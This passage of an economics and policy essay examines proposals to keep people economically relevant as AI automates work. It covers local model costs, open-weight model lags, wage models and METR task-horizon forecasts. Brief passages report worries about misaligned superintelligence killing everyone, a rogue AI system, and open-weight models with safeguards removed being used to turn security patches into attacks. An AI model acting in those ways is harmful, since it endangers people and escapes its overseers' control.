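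This also limits a home computer's speed to roughly its memory bandwidth divided by the amount of data it reads per token. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes an Apple laptop that reads 546 GB per second. With a model that needs 40 GB per token, the laptop could produce at most about 14 tokens per second, and in practice it produced 8 to 12. Newer "mixture of experts" models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. One of them, gpt-oss-120B, ran at 40 to 60 tokens per second on the same laptop.

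Until home hardware is good enough, Drago and Laine accept confidential computing in data centers. The chips keep a customer's data encrypted or isolated while processing it, and produce a cryptographic report that lets the customer check which software is running. This can prevent the data center's operator from reading the data, but the operator can still raise prices or close the customer's account, so the customer also needs a model that other data centers can run.

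### The system that costs $20,000 a year

Drago and Laine illustrate why price matters with an AI system that can mostly do some highly skilled job and costs about $20,000 a year. For illustration, suppose a firm uses it to replace an employee who costs $100,000 a year. The firm saves $80,000 a year. A person who earns, say, $60,000 a year would have to spend a third of their pretax income on the same system, and would still need to find customers. At this price, AI helps employers replace workers, but few workers could afford to use it to compete with their old employers. When Drago and Laine wrote, OpenAI was reportedly planning to charge up to $20,000 a month for its most advanced AI, twelve times as much.

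The worker could borrow the money to rent the system if it reliably earned more than it cost. But other people could rent the same system, and competition would push the price of its work down toward $20,000 a year. To earn a good living, the worker would have to add something that competitors lacked, such as local knowledge or customers' trust. This is why Diffuse combines cheap AI with personal models and personal data.

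Drago and Laine also warn that by the time individuals can afford today's best system, large companies may have a better and more expensive one. A slightly better system might win everything in a race to a scientific discovery, but extra intelligence might add little in work that depends on knowing a particular fact or carrying out a physical process. They know of no general argument that settles which case is more important.

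### From Workshop Labs to Inkling

Drago and Laine announced in April 2025 that they planned to tune language models to individual people. Workshop Labs, the company they founded to do it, offered a product called Garden under the slogan "AI that makes you irreplaceable". Users supplied their emails, documents and calendars, and the company trained a private model to learn their voice, style and areas of knowledge. New emails and documents would keep the model up to date.

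Garden put the local-knowledge argument into practice and also shows its main risk. A model that captures what makes someone valuable could help that person or help someone else replace them. The company's promise of "complete privacy" was therefore essential to the idea. Learning a person's style is much easier than giving that person an income, and Garden mainly reminded users of things and pointed out useful connections. It was an early step toward user alignment and did not attempt the economy of personal agents that Drago and Laine describe.

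Workshop Labs joined Thinking Machines Lab in April 2026. Thinking Machines says it wants to build AI that works with people and adapts to their needs, instead of focusing only on fully autonomous systems. In July it released Inkling, its first model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*). According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, the company acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available and emphasized how easily customers could adapt it. The final phase of training used data generated by other open models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so earlier open releases had made it easier for a new company to build its own model.

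SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Thinking Machines plans to earn money from Tinker, its fine-tuning service. It describes a small fine-tuned model that scored 84.7% on tests of financial reasoning, beating the most advanced closed models at less than a tenth of the cost. This supports the claim that specialized models can compete with general ones. But Axios describes the intended customers as enterprises, which may use their employees' knowledge to fine-tune company-owned models. Inkling makes companies less dependent on a few AI developers, but whether it makes workers more secure depends on how those companies use it.

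Few individuals could run Inkling at home. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) lists the memory each version needs. The table compares these figures with those for two models that fit on a laptop with 128 GB of memory.

| Model | Memory needed |
|---|---|
| Inkling, full precision | 2,000 GB |
| Inkling, compressed | 600 GB |
| Inkling-Small, compressed | 180 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, heavily compressed | 81 GB |
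| Qwen3.6 27B, compressed | 15 GB |

DeepSeek V4 Flash is slightly larger than Inkling-Small before compression, so heavier compression could probably fit Inkling-Small onto such a laptop too, with some loss of quality. Another option is to rent a dedicated server. Hugging Face offers one set up for Inkling-Small at $22 an hour, so $20,000 a year would pay for about 909 hours, or a little over three and a half hours per working day. Shared services cost individuals much less but give them less control.

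### How good are open-weight and home-run models now?

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026) measured the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI found a similar average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

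The lag may be longer in practice, because developers can tune models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The gap also varies by type of work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 matched or beat closed models at some kinds of programming, but trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work graded by experts. Under the standard Elo formula, experts would prefer the closed model's work in about 63% of comparisons. This gap is more relevant than the average because professional work is what the firms in Drago and Laine's account would automate.

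Open-weight models have lost much of their price advantage. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) compared models at budgets from 1% to three times the cost of using GPT-5. An open-weight model was the best choice at 41% of these budgets in June 2026 and at 3% by the end of October. Village is a software company and uses its own index. Cheap closed models are good news for someone worried about the $20,000 system, but control stays with the companies that sell them.

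Models that can run at home are weaker than the best available. In September, Mozilla found that the best model for a single GPU scored 23 points below the top model on a widely used index, and the best for a single server scored 10 points below. But home models have improved quickly. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the best model for a 128 GB laptop scored 10 on an earlier version of that index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026, with no increase in the laptop's memory. These scores are for uncompressed models, so the versions that run on the laptop would score slightly lower.

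The hardware costs far less than $20,000. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) gives late-November prices of $3,499.99 to $7,901 for desktop machines with 128 GB of memory. But Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026) reports that prices rose steeply over the year and attributes the rise to AI data centers, which buy the same kind of memory. So the companies that Drago and Laine want people to depend on less are raising the price of the hardware that would let people do so.

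Individuals and small firms also need the skills to run these models. In a developer survey published by Mozilla, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production less often, by 12 percentage points. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, attributes this gap more to poor tools than to the models' abilities. Developers complained most often about computing costs, security and compliance, and maintenance.

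### Policies and the rest of the program

Drago and Laine want governments to help people move into work that AI still does badly. They suggest AI tutors for people changing jobs, training in how to oversee AI, and better forecasts of which human skills will remain scarce. They also want new kinds of schools, because existing ones reward short, easily graded tasks, which are also the easiest to automate. They describe retraining as a race against AI companies, which are working to remove AI's remaining weaknesses.

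Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, and from serving as senior executives or company directors. The ban would forbid the last stage of pyramid replacement, in which a board hands strategic decisions to AI, and would ensure that an AI agent's earnings legally belong to a person. It would not stop an executive from approving whatever an AI system recommends, or a few people from owning most of the agents.

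Diffuse depends on Avert because criminals and terrorists can use widely available AI too. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best of these models only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. That short lag gives defenders little time to prepare. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's research, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

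A major attack could also end Diffuse by leading governments to centralize control of AI. According to Mozilla, the US government had considered banning open-weight models by September 2026 and decided against it. To guard against such attacks, Drago and Laine want public funding for defenses such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and using AI to rewrite insecure software. They add that a world with many capable AI systems could better resist a rogue one, unless the rogue system improved itself extremely fast.

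Democratize becomes more important as people's work loses value. A personal agent provides a secure income only if courts protect its owner's property and the government doesn't confiscate the earnings. People who own no profitable agents would need other support, such as payments from a public fund that owns shares in highly automated companies. Drago and Laine doubt that democratic institutions could guarantee this for long if the public had no economic importance, so they want Diffuse to start while firms still need workers. User alignment might also help democracy, because a model that knows a person's views in detail could act as a digital advocate, which policymakers could consult to learn what that person wants.

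## Can augmentation hold out against full automation?

Diffuse works only if people stay useful alongside AI long enough to build up their own skills, data and property. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, denies that anyone can arrange this. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), call the decision between tools that assist workers and agents that replace them a "false choice" in *The future of AI is already written*. Drago and Laine cite an estimate of falling wages by the same Matthew Barnett. Drago answered the founders point by point in *Technocalvinism*. Both sides had a business interest. Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago was then running Workshop Labs.

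### Mechanize's argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil reason roughly as follows:

1. Every invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, somebody soon makes it.
2. Societies can hold back a technology only if a substitute does nearly the same job at nearly the same cost.
3. AI that can do all work has no such substitute. It promises such rapid growth that any country refusing it would fall far behind.
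4. Agents that replace workers outcompete tools that help them, because a tool can do no more than its users have time for.
5. Somebody will therefore automate everything, and people can only choose whether to hurry it along or wait for others.

They support the claim about inventions with cases of simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. These cases suggest that one laboratory's refusal probably wouldn't stop an invention. But Drago and Laine want to change which of two possible inventions a society develops first, and the cases show much less about that.

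Barnett and colleagues contrast nuclear power with nuclear weapons to show when countries can hold back a technology. The United States could nearly stop building nuclear plants because it had coal and gas, but many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing could replace them. However, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many more could make them. The attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s is a better example of how hard restraint is, because software spreads so easily. It also supports Drago's side, since governments would have the same trouble suppressing open-weight models.

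The claim that agents outcompete tools rests on an example about cleaning rooms. A person with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand autonomous robots to clean a thousand rooms at once with no workers. The example is persuasive for work in which the person contributes only effort, but it doesn't address work that depends on knowledge the machine lacks, where Drago and Laine expect people to keep an advantage.

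### Drago's reply

Drago took the name "technocalvinism" from John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before anyone is born. He accepts that inventions have prerequisites and that separate societies often invent the same things, but he points to exceptions. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never made carts, even though people could have pushed them. The Romans made a concrete that nobody could reproduce for almost two thousand years. Drago objects that no evidence could refute the reply that every society gets the wheel eventually.

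Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations all made, but the Aztecs did without carts. This weakens that claim more than it weakens their point about competition. The Aztecs could manage without carts as long as their neighbors did too, whereas AI companies and governments watch their rivals constantly and soon fall behind if they leave a useful technology unused.

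Drago proposes differential technological development, which means speeding up safer or more useful technologies so that they arrive before harmful ones. His main example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power before it could compete, and costs fell as production grew. He also mentions the Apollo program and the AI industry, which depended heavily on decisions that made little commercial sense at the time. Google published the research behind today's language models, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return.

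These examples show that people can change how soon a technology arrives. But OpenAI's founders sped up the same general-purpose AI that Mechanize expects, so their success doesn't show that a different outcome is available. Solar power is also an imperfect comparison because a solar panel can become almost arbitrarily cheap, while a person who works with AI still has to earn a living. If the AI costs $20,000 a year and the worker costs $60,000, the pair costs four times as much as the AI alone. If the price of the AI falls to $2,000, the pair costs 31 times as much. Cheaper AI therefore makes augmentation harder to justify, unless the person adds something that more AI can't supply.

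Drago thinks two forces could still favor augmentation. The first is the shortage of AI researchers, which makes the choices of a few people matter a great deal. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $1 billion, then $1.5 billion after he turned it down. The second is what Drago calls a countermarket, in which people whose jobs are at risk will pay for tools that keep them competitive. These people far outnumber the companies that want to automate, and they try new products faster, so the makers of augmenting tools should learn faster too.

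Drago acknowledges that the countermarket is limited because its customers can pay only while they have incomes. If too many people lose their jobs first, he writes, augmentation could end up like nuclear energy, which was once practical but is now too expensive compared with the alternatives. He doesn't guarantee success, and says that Mechanize can't guarantee its forecast either.

### Is a delay worth having?

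The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barnett and colleagues agree that AI will augment people in the short run, and that barriers may delay automation. Drago and Laine concede that augmentation is temporary and may favor the most talented, and they see reasons to think that agents that do all the work will eventually outcompete systems that share it with people. But they don't dismiss augmentation just because it won't last. A society that is still democratic and prosperous when augmentation ends would know more than people do now, and would have better AI to help it decide what to do next.

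Whether the delay does more good than harm remains in dispute. Barnett and colleagues want automation sooner because they expect it to bring enormous wealth and cures that could extend billions of lives. If they are right, every year of delay leads to preventable deaths. Drago answers that narrow systems, like the protein-folding program AlphaFold, could deliver much of the science without replacing people generally.

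They also disagree about who would get the wealth. Mechanize has argued that the gains from automation will spread because rich countries already redistribute income on a huge scale, even though many wealthy people would prefer they didn't. Drago points out that this assumes states will keep today's incentives. Welfare states developed in economies that needed workers, so their record is weak evidence of what states would do in an economy that didn't need them. Barnett himself had earlier warned that people might lose their wealth to expropriation or revolution after they could no longer live on their wages.

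### Wages when computers can do all work

In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models the economy after augmentation ends. In his model, either people or computers can do any kind of work, replacing a person takes a finite amount of computing power (compute), and the supply of compute grows without limit. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from accessory work, which doesn't have to. Energy and science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and fine dining may be accessory. Computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, but people may keep some accessory work to themselves because the compute is worth more elsewhere.

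In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, the economy ends up with:

output = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute needed to replace all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. A person's wage is A times the compute needed to replace that person. Labor's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H), which falls toward zero as Q grows.

Suppose it takes 100 units of compute to replace everyone. When the economy has 100 units, workers receive half of all income. They receive 10% at 900 units and 1% at 9,900 units. Output is fifty times higher in the last case than in the first, but wages are the same. People who do accessory work earn less than the cost of replacing them.

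In this model, total wages end up higher than before AGI, because people could always leave and run their own economy without it. Restrepo notes that this reasoning fails if AI competes with workers for a limited resource. Land and energy are such resources, and Barnett's forecast of wages below subsistence depends on them. Even if total wages rise, some workers can lose heavily.

If compute is scarce, the economy automates tasks gradually and total wages never fall on the way to this outcome. If compute is plentiful but companies are still working out how to automate each task, wages can drop suddenly whenever they succeed. Workers in the last jobs to be automated would earn unusually high pay for a while, purely by luck.

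Applied to Drago and Laine's proposals, the model implies that owning compute matters more than the knowledge in a personal AI agent. If compute can substitute for someone's local knowledge, the cost of that compute limits what the knowledge can earn. A person with a well-trained agent but no hardware would own little of value. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a dividend from compute, or treating it as a partly public resource, like land. Both ideas resemble the public fund in Democratize more than the economy of personal agents in Diffuse.

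The model also describes the loss of leverage that Laine fears. Restrepo writes, "If tomorrow half the population stopped working, no one would notice," in which case a strike would achieve nothing. But the model doesn't include a government, so it can't show whether the owners of compute would share their income.

### How much time is there?

Drago and Laine estimated the time available from data by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Drago and Laine calculated that AI would need almost 7 years to handle one-month tasks with 80% success, and almost 9 years for one-year tasks. The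 formula is:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

Their figures follow from a starting horizon of about 15 minutes, a doubling time of seven months, and a calendar month of 730 hours, which includes nights and weekends. A month of full-time work is closer to 167 hours, and a working year is about 2,000. With those targets, the same starting horizon and doubling time give about 5.5 and 7.6 years, so Drago and Laine's choice of units added more than a year to each forecast.

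Progress has also accelerated. METR's chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted later models' scores on a general index of AI capability into an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by September. The table keeps Drago and Laine's calendar months and years, so only the AI figures change. The last row uses an estimate from OpenAI's own work.

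| 80% horizon at the start | Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (early 2025) | 7 months | 6.7 years, about 2032 | 8.8 years, about 2034 |
| 1 hour (February 2026) | 4 months | 3.2 years, about 2029 | 4.4 years, about 2030 |
| 26.7 hours (September 2026, converted) | 4 months | 1.6 years, about 2028 | 2.8 years, about 2029 |
| 12 minutes (work inside OpenAI, 2026) | 7 months | 6.9 years, about 2033 | 9.0 years, about 2035 |

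The forecast was therefore several years too slow for the kind of task METR measures. Errors in the starting horizon have a limited effect on the forecast dates because the formula takes the horizon's logarithm. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in timing the human testers could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a four-month doubling time, an error of that size would move the dates by only about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

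We have less reason to be confident that the trend will continue. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Some of the earlier progress was therefore easier than it looked, because going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

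The last row of the table comes from Naam's main objection, that ordinary work is messier than METR's tests. His 26.7 hours is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's estimate for tasks in its own research. The equivalent for Google is about 9 minutes. Starting from OpenAI's figure and using the old doubling time of seven months gives almost exactly the answer Drago and Laine wrote in 2025, but counted from late 2026.

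Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no system could reach 80% success. The 12-minute figure may therefore understate what AI can do.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly warns against reading time horizons as forecasts of job losses. The tasks are mostly in software, come with clear instructions and have answers that a computer can check. The human times resemble those of a new hire or contractor rather than an experienced employee who already knows the project. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes newer METR tests that include work requiring judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations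 useful. Drago and Laine had expected AI to take longer to master vague tasks that depend on context, and this part of their forecast has held up better than the dates.

### The example of Cursor

Drago and Laine also gave a commercial example, the AI code editor Cursor, which was the fastest-growing AI startup when they wrote. They said it kept the programmer more firmly in charge than many less successful rivals did.

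Cursor soon moved toward agents. Version 2.0, released in October 2025, organized its interface around agents instead of files and could run several in parallel. By 2026 a programmer could hand Cursor a whole task and review the result. The programmer still sets the goal and approves the code, which is the managerial role that Drago and Laine hoped people would keep. But one person supervising several agents may do work that a team used to be employed to do.

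Cursor was always weak evidence that augmentation can last, because Barnett and colleagues would also expect programmers to want close control while AI made frequent mistakes. Cursor's change of direction suggests that a company selling augmentation will sell more automation as soon as its models are good enough.

### Would something worse happen first?

Some readers on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a major topic, thought Drago and Laine were worrying about the wrong danger. One argued that an AI system able to run the whole economy could also make weapons, and that companies were heading for superintelligence they couldn't control. Such a system might kill everyone before unemployment became the main problem.

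Laine agreed that job losses won't matter if misaligned superintelligence kills everyone in 2027. But if it doesn't, people could still lose their economic role to AI that obeys its owners, and he thought somebody should prepare for that. This is a good reason for some people to work on the problem, but how much effort it deserves compared with controlling AI depends on how likely each outcome is.

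Another reader thought an AI-enabled coup, propaganda or lobbying would threaten people sooner than a loss of economic power. Laine replied that coups and lobbying become easier once the economy no longer needs the population, but conceded that the series mentions propaganda only in passing. The reader countered that rapid AI progress and moments of crisis help a coup at least as much as the intelligence curse. A small group with an AI army could indeed seize power while most people still had jobs. Augmentation would then offer little protection beyond the new rulers' continued need for workers.

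The objection about misuse applies to the remedy itself, and Drago and Laine answer it with Avert. They prefer defenses to a lockdown of the technology, and they consider a lockdown the most likely way to bring on the intelligence curse. They want government projects to build these defenses, modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped Covid vaccines into production.

Drago and Laine don't expect any single defense to work every time, so they rely on several layers. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an attacker with capable AI may look for a method that avoids all three.

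### Doubts about mass replacement

Other critics think the danger is less sudden than Drago and Laine suggest. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan considers AI as transformative as the industrial revolution, but expects it to amplify what people can do and advises them to build skills that complement it. People who expect to be replaced may instead rush to get rich and miss the best time to learn.

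This challenges the speed of pyramid replacement more than its direction. Drago and Laine also describe a gradual process, and even a slow one could leave people without bargaining power. But augmentation becomes more useful the slower replacement is.

Narayanan makes an exception for a break with past trends, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. There are early signs of such self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes from a study of Anthropic and ranges from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own research work. This also weakens one of Drago's hopes, because scarce human researchers have less influence once AI can do more of their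 job. But, as Narayanan argues, faster research doesn't by itself make other companies reorganize faster.

Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, question whether firms can automate their way up the pyramid. They argue that imperfect automation is not a first step toward perfect automation, just as jumping halfway across a canyon is not a first step toward crossing it. In 1984, General Motors opened a "factory of the future" where robots fitted the wrong bumpers and spray-painted each other. GM closed it in 1992. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, out of practice at flying by hand, lost control of a plane that was still flyable. Autor and Manyika prefer tools like the heads-up display, which shows pilots the plane's path while they keep flying it.

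Autor and Manyika's example from medicine can support either augmentation or automation. Researchers gave radiologists an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of them, but the radiologists' diagnoses did not improve on average. Autor and Manyika blame the tool's design, because it couldn't explain its reasoning or use the patient's history. A hospital manager might conclude that the human was the weak part of the team, like the chief executive in Drago and Laine's story of 2030.

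Autor and Manyika wrote in August 2025 that AI would not be ready to "jump the canyon" for most of the next decade. They accept automation where it works, as in car transmissions, and think AI may one day relieve people of driving. Their argument for augmentation therefore holds only while AI can't do the whole job reliably. They also warn that collaborative tools help experts more than beginners, who struggle to notice the AI's mistakes. Meanwhile, they warn, AI is taking over the tasks beginners used to learn from. Firms that adopt such tools could keep their senior staff and still stop hiring juniors.
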